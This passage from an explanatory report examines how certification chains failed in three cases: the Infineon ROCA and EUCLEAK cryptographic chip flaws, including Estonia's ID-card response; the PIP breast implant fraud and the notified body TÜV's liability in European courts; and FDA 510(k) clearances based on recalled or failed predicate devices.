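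*Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers* (Busvine, 2017, Reuters) reported that the researchers estimated the worst-case cost of breaking a key at about $40,000 in rented computing for a 2048-bit key and $76 for a 1024-bit key. Within weeks, two cryptographers, Bernstein and Lange, suggested that graphics cards might cut the average cost for the longer key to about $2,000 in energy, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

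Infineon replied that Fast Prime was officially certified and that the certification process had found no mathematical weaknesses. This is a fair defence of the company, but it reflects badly on the evaluation, because it suggests that the evaluators had considered the method and let it pass. They had some excuse, because going by the figures in Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, a prime in a 2048-bit key still had roughly 320 random bits out of 1,024, far too many to guess. The danger came from the structure of the remaining bits, and exploiting it took new mathematics.

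It is also unclear whether the laboratories could see the library's source code. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification, while the later EUCLEAK paper assumes that evaluation laboratories have the source code. Both could be true if the laboratory that evaluates the chip sees the source code but the one that evaluates the card does not.

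The flawed library ended up in identity cards, passports, login tokens and the security chips of laptops from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. Nemec and colleagues estimated at least tens of millions of affected devices. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) later put the figure at a billion chips or more. In the 2023 study, Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 Common Criteria certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to one of those 16. Their tool could not determine why one certificate mentioned another, so some of the products behind those 119 certificates may well have been safe.

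### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and to log in to about 5,000 public and private services. About 800,000 cards, issued from October 2014 onwards, had the flaw.

The first official warning came on 20 June 2017, when an affected Austrian e-health provider sent an incident report to all EU member states through the eIDAS notification system. The report named two versions of the CardOS card and the company that had put them together, but not Infineon. Estonia's card was a different product on a different certified Infineon chip, and the Estonian government did not realise that the warning concerned its card.

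Janovsky and colleagues tested whether better records would have helped. They started from the two cards in the Austrian report, followed the references down to two chips, and then looked for everything that cited those chips. They found more than a hundred certificates, but Estonia's was not among them. They reached it only by starting again from every chip that contained the faulty version of the library. Several separately certified chips contained that library, and a map of which products cite which does not show that they share it.

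Estonia learned of the problem on 30 August 2017, when the researchers themselves told RIA. In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), RIA concluded that both the international channels and the vendors had failed it. It thought the notification systems suited incidents that had already done harm but did not work well for a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

Estonia then had to choose between security and a functioning state. When the researchers published a summary on 16 October, the police, who issue the cards, saw no reason to suspend anything, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. On 3 November they suspended the digital certificates of 760,000 cards. The prime minister said officials had by then learned that the flaw affected cards and computers around the world.

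On 25 October, Estonia released a software update that switched the cards to elliptic-curve signatures, which the chip already supported and ROCA did not affect. People could install it at home with a card reader. Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the solution, estimated that new cards would have taken at least a year. Estonia also could not generate better keys on a secure computer and load them onto the old cards, because a legally binding signature required a key that the card itself had generated and that had never left it.

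By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government then revoked the digital certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, which still worked as identity and travel documents. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

Signatures made before the suspension stayed valid. Legally binding signatures in Estonia carry a time-stamp, which, as Cybernetica points out, can prove that a signature existed before the flaw became public. This rule is sensible, because without it years of contracts would have been open to dispute. But a time-stamp proves only when somebody signed. Infineon had known of the flaw since February 2017, and anyone who had discovered it independently could have forged signatures with valid time-stamps, though there is no evidence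 that anyone did.

### What happened to the security certificates

The product certificates changed less visibly than the digital ones. BSI's addendum to its report on the CardOS card cites a confidential "impact analysis" dated 21 June 2017, the day after the Austrian warning. The card's security certificate ran until 1 September 2019, almost two years after the public disclosure, according to the listing in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. Leaving it in force may have been defensible, because the card could also sign with elliptic curves. But a buyer who looked only at the certificate's dates would have learned nothing about the RSA keys. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that certification bodies publish these impact analyses and state why a certificate ended.

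The law is stricter further along the chain. According to the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO), a company that issued digital certificates for a signature card must revoke them once the card loses its approved status. The CRA and the AI Act have no comparable rule for a withdrawn EUCC certificate. The revocation rule affected Austrian businesses in June 2025, when the approval of the ACOS-ID 2.1 card lapsed and they could no longer use it to sign cash-register receipts. But the rule applies only once approval ends, and CardOS 5.3 was still approved at that point, until 2027 at the latest.

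### EUCLEAK

Seven years after ROCA, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips, found a flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve code. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) shows how the flaw exposes private keys used for ECDSA, a common signature method that uses a fresh secret number for every signature. The chip performs a calculation called modular inversion on that number, and in Infineon's library the duration of the steps depended on the number. Infineon multiplied the number by a random value to disguise it, but the random value was too short to hide it. Someone with a probe near the chip could time the steps from its electromagnetic signal, reconstruct the secret number and calculate the private key.

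Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years and went unnoticed in about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the Common Criteria. The paper's overview of Infineon's chip families adds up to 77 certification reports, plus 27 reports on smaller changes. The 77 reports cover only 19 chip models, since many are renewals, and nearly all come from the BSI, so evaluators had far fewer than 77 independent chances to find the flaw. An evaluator who renews a certificate will naturally concentrate on what has changed, and the vulnerable calculation apparently stayed the same.

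The attack is much harder to carry out than ROCA. The attacker must get hold of the device, open its case, and have an oscilloscope, custom software and considerable skill. Recording the signals takes a few minutes and the calculation takes an hour to a day, and the attacker must repeat both for every key on the device. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular login token, but advises people to keep using theirs because phishing is a more likely threat than someone stealing the token and attacking it in a laboratory.

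He tested no passports or identity cards. Estonia's emergency update had switched its cards to elliptic curves, and the cards used an Infineon chip from the same SLE78 family as the YubiKey's. It is unclear whether they ran the vulnerable code, because large card makers often write their own libraries. The same uncertainty applies to a German signature card with an SLE78 chip, which SRC Security Research & Consulting (2018) approved under eIDAS until the end of 2025.

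Roche told Infineon, Yubico (the maker of the YubiKey) and the German and French cybersecurity agencies about the flaw on 19 April 2024. Both agencies replied within days and later met him to discuss the details. Yubico, which was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, shipped the new version on 6 May. Infineon never clearly confirmed that all its chips were affected. By 26 July it had a working patch, which used a longer random value.

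Infineon offered Roche a patched chip to test. He declined because he could not properly verify the fix without the source code, and left that to the evaluation laboratories. This was reasonable, since only those laboratories have the necessary access, although the evaluation system had missed the original flaw.

To Roche's knowledge, the patched library had not passed a certification when he published in September. So for a time, card makers who wanted Infineon's library had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. Most devices already in use, including older YubiKeys, cannot be updated to the repaired version.

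### How far a flaw can spread

ROCA and EUCLEAK are only two cases, and Infineon may have been unlucky. To see how often certified products depend on one another, Janovsky and colleagues in 2024 mapped the references among all 5,394 products with a Common Criteria certificate as of November 2023. Software searched each product's public documents for other products' certificate numbers and found 2,712 references. Two researchers read a sample of 400 and separated those that showed reuse of a component from those that mentioned an earlier version of the product. They then trained a classifier to sort the rest, and it gets about one in ten wrong.

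About 31% of the products refer to at least one other. Most of the dependence is in smartcards, where 62% reuse a certified component, compared with less than 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. The component that the most products rely on is an Infineon chip with the ROCA library, with 77 others depending on it directly or indirectly. Of all smartcards with a valid certificate, 23% relied on at least one of the ten most relied-on products, all of which were chips.

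A flaw in one product may not spread to another that references it, because a card may never use the faulty function. The researchers checked 245 references by hand, in 15 clusters of connected products. In 69% of the references, one product contained the other as a whole. They left out the largest cluster, with 707 products, because it was too big to read. A serious flaw in a popular chip would therefore probably reach most of the products that reference it.

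Janovsky and colleagues also see advantages in this arrangement. Specialists examine each layer separately, and explicit references let people trace a flaw, which is much harder with an uncertified library that no document mentions. Chips that more certified products depend on also tend to have somewhat higher assurance levels.

It is hard to establish whether chips certified at higher levels are safer. The 2023 study found that products certified at higher levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average, but hardly fewer of them. It had to exclude smartcards, however, because the main public vulnerability database contained only two distinct flaws for them. The study also criticizes the practice of vendors paying the laboratories, which gives a laboratory a reason to pass products that should fail.

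The certification bodies do not always follow the 18-month rule either. Among composite smartcards, the share that relied on an older certificate was 1% in the Dutch scheme, 19% in the French and 23% in the German, although unpublished re-evaluations may explain part of this. The French share fell to 4% for certificates issued since 2020. After a component's certificate is archived, products with valid certificates keep relying on it for more than a year on average.

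In one case, the certification body archived four certificates after someone discovered a vulnerability, then quickly issued new ones by reusing the old evaluation results. A later certificate for an electronic passport application still cited the compromised versions.

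## PIP breast implants: what a notified body's certificate did and did not check

Unlike the laboratories that missed Infineon's flaws, which had the chips in hand, the assessor in the PIP breast implant case worked mainly from documents and factory visits. For more than seven years, it did not notice that many implants contained a different silicone from the one in the manufacturer's file. The scandal contributed to a reform of Europe's device assessors and led to more than a decade of lawsuits over what a notified body has to check and whether patients can sue when it misses something.

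### The gel in the file and the gel in the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants, including a model filled with silicone gel. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system, meaning the procedures it used to design, make and check its products. TÜV approved the system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

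In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, the same class as the sutures described earlier, and manufacturers had until 1 March 2004 to have existing models reassessed. PIP sent TÜV the design file for its gel implant on 25 February 2004. The file named a medical gel from the American supplier Nusil. TÜV certified the design 19 days later, on 15 March. PIP had chosen the quality-system route, which did not require anyone to open a finished implant.

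The file was already wrong when TÜV received it. French criminal investigators later established that PIP had started using another gel in October 2002, the month TÜV first renewed its approval. According to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*, this gel was an industrial silicone that cost a seventh as much as the medical kind. The design certificate therefore covered an implant that PIP had, at least in part, stopped making.

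### Thirteen audits

TÜV counted 13 audits of PIP between October 1997 and January 2010, on average 11.5 months apart. The German courts counted eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. The figures may differ because TÜV's count covers a longer period.

TÜV described its method as sampling. Auditors reviewed some of the documents, questioned some of the staff and followed randomly chosen batches of implants through production. Most of the auditors came from TÜV Rheinland France, a subcontracted affiliate that was not itself a notified body.

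The audits found significant and recurring faults in how PIP sterilised its products and handled complaints, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second judgment from the same day. The auditors were also unable to check a complaints database that PIP had set up in February 2006. They still recommended keeping the certification, and the French courts held that they had played down their findings. TÜV replied that PIP had corrected each fault in good time.

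*TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector* (Yeo, 2015) summarises a French appeal judgment on how PIP prepared for the visits. While the auditors were there, the factory used the Nusil gel. Staff had hidden the barrels of the other gel, cleared away everything connected with making it and received strict instructions on how to behave.

PIP's concealment was incomplete, however. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but did not invent purchases of the approved Nusil gel. The records therefore showed that purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 gel implants, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors visited the factory from 24 to 26 November 2004 and checked the purchasing department.

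### How the fraud came to light

According to DW, doctors noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. The French devices regulator, AFSSAPS, inspected the company on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a gel other than Nusil's. Two weeks later PIP went into liquidation. Because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

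According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the regulator (since renamed ANSM) estimated that about 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had PIP implants, and recorded more than 7,500 ruptures. More than 18,000 women in France had had their implants removed by the time of a 2018 court ruling. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* gives a higher worldwide estimate of up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries.

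It is unclear how much earlier the rupture figures could have exposed PIP. TÜV cited a report by the French authorities that put the cumulative rupture rate at about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers' implants, with a rise only at the end of 2009. TÜV also pointed out that the law did not entitle it to receive incident reports, and said that an American decision in 2000 refusing to authorise PIP's silicone implants never reached it. As with the Austrian warning about smartcards, some of the people who could have used the information did not get it.

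French courts convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud. But the company was insolvent, so the women who had received the implants and the distributors who had sold them sought compensation from TÜV.

### What the law required, what TÜV did and what people believed

Directive 93/42 required TÜV to audit PIP's quality system, including a visit to the factory, and to examine the design file. TÜV also had to carry out "appropriate" periodic inspections to check whether PIP was applying the approved system. If the system followed the harmonised standards, TÜV had to presume it was adequate. The directive also allowed TÜV to visit unannounced, ask for tests and demand further information where there was good reason.

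TÜV made no unannounced visits and never had an implant examined. Courts have disagreed about whether it looked at PIP's business records. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), relying on the facts a German court had sent it, states that TÜV never inspected the records. The French courts found that the auditors had examined purchase orders for raw materials. In the criminal investigation, the auditors had said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit. Both accounts may be right in a sense, if the auditors read the orders to see whether PIP followed its purchasing procedure but never added up the quantities.

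The marking on the finished implant suggested much more than this. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* reports that in 2013 a commercial court in Toulon took the view that a notified body that certifies a product guarantees that it meets a recognised safety standard. The Cour de cassation later accepted a more careful version, that the CE marking is meant to assure people that manufacturing has been under strict control, and that users trust it for that reason. The courts reasoned from the marking's purpose and did not survey surgeons or patients, but it seems unlikely that surgeons told patients that nobody had checked the implant itself, only the manufacturer's procedures.

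After *Medipac*, a sceptical public hospital could do little about this except alert the national authority. An inspection by the national authority eventually exposed PIP.

People also relied on the CE marking in countries where it had no legal force. More than a thousand women, many of them in Venezuela and Colombia, were parties to one of the French cases. TÜV argued that the marking only lets a device circulate in Europe, and that each foreign government decides what to admit. The Cour de cassation accepted the lower court's reasoning that users outside the EU also trusted the marking and that the contracts of PIP's exclusive distributors listed it as a feature of the product. When AFSSAPS raised the alarm, authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico issued warnings, suspended sales or advised distributors to stop selling.

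### Schmitt: a duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second held that TÜV's work did not serve to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough unless something suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

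In *Schmitt* (case C-219/15), the Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or examine business records. The directive allowed these measures but did not require them. The Court rejected the argument, made by some of the parties, that they were therefore entirely optional. It reasoned that notified bodies need some discretion because the law requires them to be expert and independent. But they must also suspend or withdraw a certificate when a manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, and that duty would be "a dead letter" if they could ignore warning signs. A notified body therefore has "a duty to be alert", and when there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

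The Court also corrected the German judges on the purpose of the assessment, which is to protect the people who receive the device. But that purpose did not by itself entitle them to claim damages under EU law. The directive did not mention such claims, and the Court thought that requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance was not enough to create them. It left the conditions for liability to each member state, as long as national rules treat these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and do not make them impossible in practice.

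Many legal scholars consider this inconsistent, because the Court recognised that the rules protect patients but gave patients no EU remedy when an assessor breaks them. Winau, Kaiser and colleagues find the criticism convincing in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*. As a result of the ruling, women with the same implant and certificate may have different rights depending on where they live.

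In Germany, patients sought compensation by arguing that TÜV's contract with PIP should protect them, since German law sometimes lets a third party benefit from a contract between two others. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument. It reasoned that a manufacturer hires a notified body to get access to the market and has no interest of its own in bringing patients into the contract. That probably describes manufacturers' motives accurately, but it fits poorly with the purpose that the EU court had just given to the same assessment. Patients can still try to sue in tort, the law of wrongs outside a contract. Winau and colleagues describe the overall position as complex and dependent on the facts of each case.

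### The purchase records in the French courts

The French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In November 2013 the Toulon court held that it was and awarded about 1,700 women provisional payments of €3,000 each. The court thought that TÜV's job was easy, since PIP was allowed to use only one gel, and that an unannounced visit would undoubtedly have uncovered the other one. TÜV paid out €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, because the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence refused to suspend the judgment. In July 2015 the same appeal court cleared TÜV completely. It considered PIP's deception so thorough that TÜV, which had no power to search the premises, could not have discovered the second gel whatever it did.

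The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in October 2018, applying *Schmitt*. TÜV itself said its auditors had checked PIP's raw-material records. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* explains that this mattered because a closer look might have shown that the amount of Nusil gel PIP bought bore no relation to the number of implants it sold. Once there were signs of non-compliance, TÜV had to inspect the devices or the purchase records, or visit without warning.

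*Schmitt* had left open what counts as a sign, and French courts decided that a mismatch in the manufacturer's own figures can be one. This made TÜV's position much harder, because its auditors had looked at the documents containing the mismatch and it could no longer say that it had received no warning.

Two appeal courts then ruled against TÜV in 2021 but disagreed about the period for which it was liable. In February the court in Aix upheld two earlier judgments from Toulon. It admitted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others, whose papers did not prove that they had the model TÜV had certified, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards. In May the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held TÜV liable only from September 2006, when the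 judges thought accumulated problems should have prompted an unannounced visit, to April 2010. It awarded women provisional sums of €3,000 or €6,000. TÜV's lawyer said that the Paris ruling contradicted both *Schmitt* and a judgment by the appeal court in Versailles that January, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV and its French affiliate were at fault, but found problems with the dates the Aix and Paris courts had used. The Aix court had contradicted itself, because PIP started using the wrong gel only in late 2002 and the auditors should have caught the discrepancy in November 2004. The Paris court had started too late in the case of one distributor, because the gel figures were already a warning sign before September 2006. The Cour de cassation sent both matters to the appeal court in Lyon. The date matters to the women because an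 assessor's mistake can only have harmed those who received implants after a careful assessor would have stopped the sales. On that reasoning, a woman who received hers in 2003 may have no claim against TÜV, even though TÜV had approved PIP's quality system.

The court also upheld the finding against the French affiliate, whose ties to PIP had grown steadily closer. The affiliate managed PIP's commercial relations with TÜV in Germany and set the notified body's fee. The auditors who assessed PIP therefore worked for a company that also handled PIP as a customer.

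Final payments have begun in some cases. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In two more PIP judgments, in January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable where it should have made unannounced inspections (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

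### Could a short audit have caught it?

TÜV has argued throughout that PIP deceived everyone, including the health authorities, and that the law neither required notified bodies to detect deliberate fraud nor gave them the means to do so. TEAM-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, agrees. Its director told Yeo that an audit of two or three days a year can hardly be expected to uncover a concealed crime, and that manufacturers are responsible for their products and notified bodies for their assessments. She added that if notified bodies had to pay for their clients' frauds, insurance costs could put them out of business. Jones Day warned in its note on the 2018 ruling that liability would strain a system that already had too few assessors.

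Much of this argument is reasonable. A few auditors with a list of procedures to get through are not fraud investigators, and a general duty to uncover fraud would make every certificate slower and more expensive, including those for honest manufacturers. But the argument is weaker for the purchase records, because the auditors already spent some of their two or three days on them.

TÜV replied more specifically that the comparison was harder than it looks in hindsight. PIP bought seven other silicone gels from Nusil as well as many other materials, and it made several kinds of implant. To find a shortfall, an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the year's production needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. An auditor in 2004 had no particular reason to choose that gel, whereas the investigators in 2010 knew what to look for.

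This would be a good defence for a small shortfall in gel purchases, but PIP bought no gel in 2004, when it made roughly three times its usual number of implants. Old stock could hardly have covered that. Gel was also the implants' main ingredient and the one the design file specified by brand. The Cour de cassation accepted the finding that the anomaly was obvious and that simply asking Nusil about its deliveries would have confirmed it.

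### When the manufacturer supplies the evidence

PIP wrote the design file, kept the purchasing database and decided what the auditors would find in the factory. The same preparations could defeat each announced visit, so the 13 audits, like the repeated evaluations of Infineon's chips, were not separate chances to find the problem.

The documents still led the auditors to real problems with sterilisation and complaints, which PIP had not hidden or had not thought worth hiding. This kind of assessment probably works fairly well for an honest but careless manufacturer. It can also catch a dishonest one if the assessor compares documents that the manufacturer did not think to make consistent.

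If PIP had also forged orders for Nusil gel, the assessor would have needed evidence from outside the company's control, such as the supplier's delivery figures or a laboratory analysis of an implant bought from a distributor. An unannounced visit would probably have worked too, since the French courts found that PIP's employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The European Commission began requiring unannounced inspections in 2013, but in July 2026 the TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that a new reform would largely abolish them.

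The duty to be alert applies when there is evidence of a problem, so an assessor that reads fewer documents is less likely to come under it. TÜV lost in France partly because its auditors had looked at the purchase orders. The German appeal court understood that they had not, and found no fault. *Schmitt* limits this effect somewhat, because a notified body must always use due diligence and satisfy itself that the manufacturer applies its quality system. But a cautious lawyer could still advise a notified body to keep its audits narrow.

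An outside assessment under the AI Act covers much the same things as TÜV's did, a quality management system and technical documentation that the provider writes. Winau and colleagues found that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not expressly make notified bodies liable to people harmed by an AI system the bodies had approved. They concluded that liability would depend on national law, as in *Schmitt*. They also see a particular need for penalties because the provider pays the notified body.

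## Medical devices cleared because they resemble earlier ones

In the United States, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes the kind of decision that Europe left to TÜV in the PIP case. For most devices it reviews, the FDA asks whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate, rather than directly asking whether it is safe. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device, and so on back through several decades. Researchers have traced some of these chains in FDA records and counted the recalls along them. Nobody can do this yet for the chain from an EUCC certificate to the AI Act, so the American record is useful evidence of what happens in long chains.

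### What the FDA compares

The route is called 510(k), after a section that Congress added to the law in 1976, when it first set up a system for regulating medical devices. Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk and meant high-risk (Class III) devices to go through premarket approval, a stricter route that requires clinical data. Makers of most moderate-risk devices instead notify the FDA at least 90 days before they plan to start selling, then wait for an order finding the device equivalent to an earlier one. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a lawyer's defence of the 510(k) route, puts the route's share at 98% of the devices that need a review. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals.

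The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if these differ significantly (in materials or energy source, for example), the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one and raises no different questions of safety. Under the statute (text on govinfo), the FDA may ask for clinical data on such differences, but it may request only the minimum needed for the comparison. It normally takes the intended use from the manufacturer's proposed label. It cannot refuse clearance because the factory breaks manufacturing rules, unless the breach is likely to create a serious health risk.

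The FDA decides on each new device submitted for 510(k) clearance, and it can ask for tests or refuse. An accredited outside firm may review some devices, but the law still requires a finding by the FDA. Under Article 27 of the EU's CRA, by contrast, a certificate creates a presumption without any official looking at the product. The 510(k) chain also runs from product to product under a single law, so it is a transfer only in a loose sense.

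For each clearance, the FDA compares the new device with an earlier one, called the predicate, but does not reassess whether the predicate was any good. Small differences can therefore add up over a series of clearances, even if every comparison is careful.

Congress did not plan for long chains. According to Shapiro, it meant the comparison as a transitional measure, to stop companies that already had devices on sale in 1976 from gaining an advantage over newcomers with much the same product. Until 1990 an applicant had to trace its chain back to a device from before 1976. Congress then dropped that requirement, and an applicant now needs to cite only a recent predicate. The FDA's standard letter still includes the old date. In its clearance letter for X-Clever, a medical image processing system that LG Electronics submitted in February 2024, the FDA found the system equivalent to devices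 marketed before 28 May 1976 or to devices reclassified since.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

The ASR XL was an artificial hip from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, in which a metal ball turned in a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA records, some obtained through freedom-of-information requests, to trace the implant's ancestry through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, including stems, 52 socket components, and 15 femoral heads and sleeves.

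The chain ended in three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. All three were in use before the FDA's review system existed, so the chain did not begin with a premarket review of clinical evidence. They had gone out of production long before 2008 because patients who had them needed repeat surgery, known as revision, much more often than patients with other hips.

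Even perfect equivalence would therefore have shown only that the ASR XL was as good as hips that had failed. The equivalence was also imperfect. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate".

Australia's national joint registry reported a high revision rate for the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide the next year. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the first Australian warning about the ASR range to 2007, four years after DePuy introduced a related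 version for resurfacing the joint. So some relevant evidence from patients probably existed before the FDA cleared the ASR XL. The law also required manufacturers relying on certain old Class III predicates to search for adverse data on them and summarise it for the FDA, so the agency should have had the record of the old hips.

Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have exposed the problem, because the difference was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. This is plausible, but a national registry covers far more patients than most trials, so a trial of a few hundred people might have needed longer to show the difference.

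The ASR XL was unusual because it was a Class III device, which should have required premarket approval, but the law let such devices use the 510(k) route until the FDA had dealt with each type. Congress told the agency in 1990 to set a schedule for this, and 19 types still remained in December 2012. Shapiro calls this a transitional problem with no bearing on how the route works for moderate-risk devices. The FDA did act on the hips themselves by ordering manufacturers in May 2011 to run follow-up studies, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes.

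Hip implants are not the only devices whose chains start with thin evidence, though Shapiro is right that one hip implant is no reason to condemn thousands of infusion pumps and thermometers. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and one of those had 183 descendants. Six had no public summary. The other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none contained clinical data. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but nobody outside the agency can check.

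### Predicates with a recall behind them

The statute rules out a predicate only if the FDA removed the device from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. This excludes very few devices, because manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves, and Shapiro counts only a handful of mandatory recall orders ever. A device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate, as UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explained. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law obliged the agency to accept such predicates. This is close to a withdrawal failure, except that it results from the wording of the statute rather than an oversight.

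Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 measured what happens to devices with such predicates. "Class I" refers to the least risky devices but the most serious recalls.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices with a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. That percentage means little without a baseline, so the researchers also built a matched comparison group. Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves as devices that relied on the matched predicates. The 95% confidence interval is wide (3.59 to 11.40), but even the low end is a large difference.

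In a broader study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) used software to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the devices had had a Class I or Class II recall. The probability of such a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), or roughly one device in five instead of one in nine. However, only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, were in this higher-risk group, and 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall.

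Both studies are observational and cannot show that flaws pass from a predicate to its descendants. If infusion pumps are hard to make, for example, a new pump and its predicate, usually an older pump, will both have more recalls than average even if they share no faults. The same company may also have made both in the same factory. Matching and statistical adjustment can remove some of these effects, but probably not all. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and people may watch a device family more closely once it has a bad record.

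The findings still support treating a predicate's recall history as a warning sign, since a warning sign does not have to be a cause. They are much weaker evidence of how many recalls a ban on recalled predicates would prevent. Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards in the choice of predicates, while Everhart and colleagues wrote that regulators would have to "weigh multiple factors" before changing the rules, as MedTech Dive reported.

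Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, was not alarmed by the results. In an interview with Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, he pointed out that many recalls are only corrections, and that a manufacturer may have fixed the fault by the time somebody cites the device. Both are good points, but the first applies mainly to the study by Everhart and colleagues, since Kadakia and colleagues counted only the most serious recalls. The second applies mainly to the Kadakia study, since Everhart and colleagues counted predicates whose recalls were still ongoing. Henry also concluded from the results that manufacturers should keep monitoring their predicates for as long as those remain on sale.

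According to Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 of these recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices cleared through the route. This comparison makes the recalls look rarer than they were, because it sets five years of recalls against some forty years of clearances, at about 3,000 a year. But the FDA has a point that serious recalls are rare, and a risk six times as high can still be small.

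It is also unclear whether the stricter route, premarket approval, would do better by this measure. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, but that the hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval, and 7.3 times as high for high-risk recalls. These figures don't settle which review is better, because nearly all devices use the 510(k) route, so most recalls will come from it, and premarket approval handles the most dangerous devices. A later study of 193 devices with premarket approval found few links between the evidence before approval and later recalls, and stressed surveillance after sale (summarised in RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*). That surveillance has problems too. In December 2025 Congress's audit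 office called on the FDA to address limitations in its oversight of recalls (GAO, *Medical Device Recalls*, 2025).

### The case for comparing

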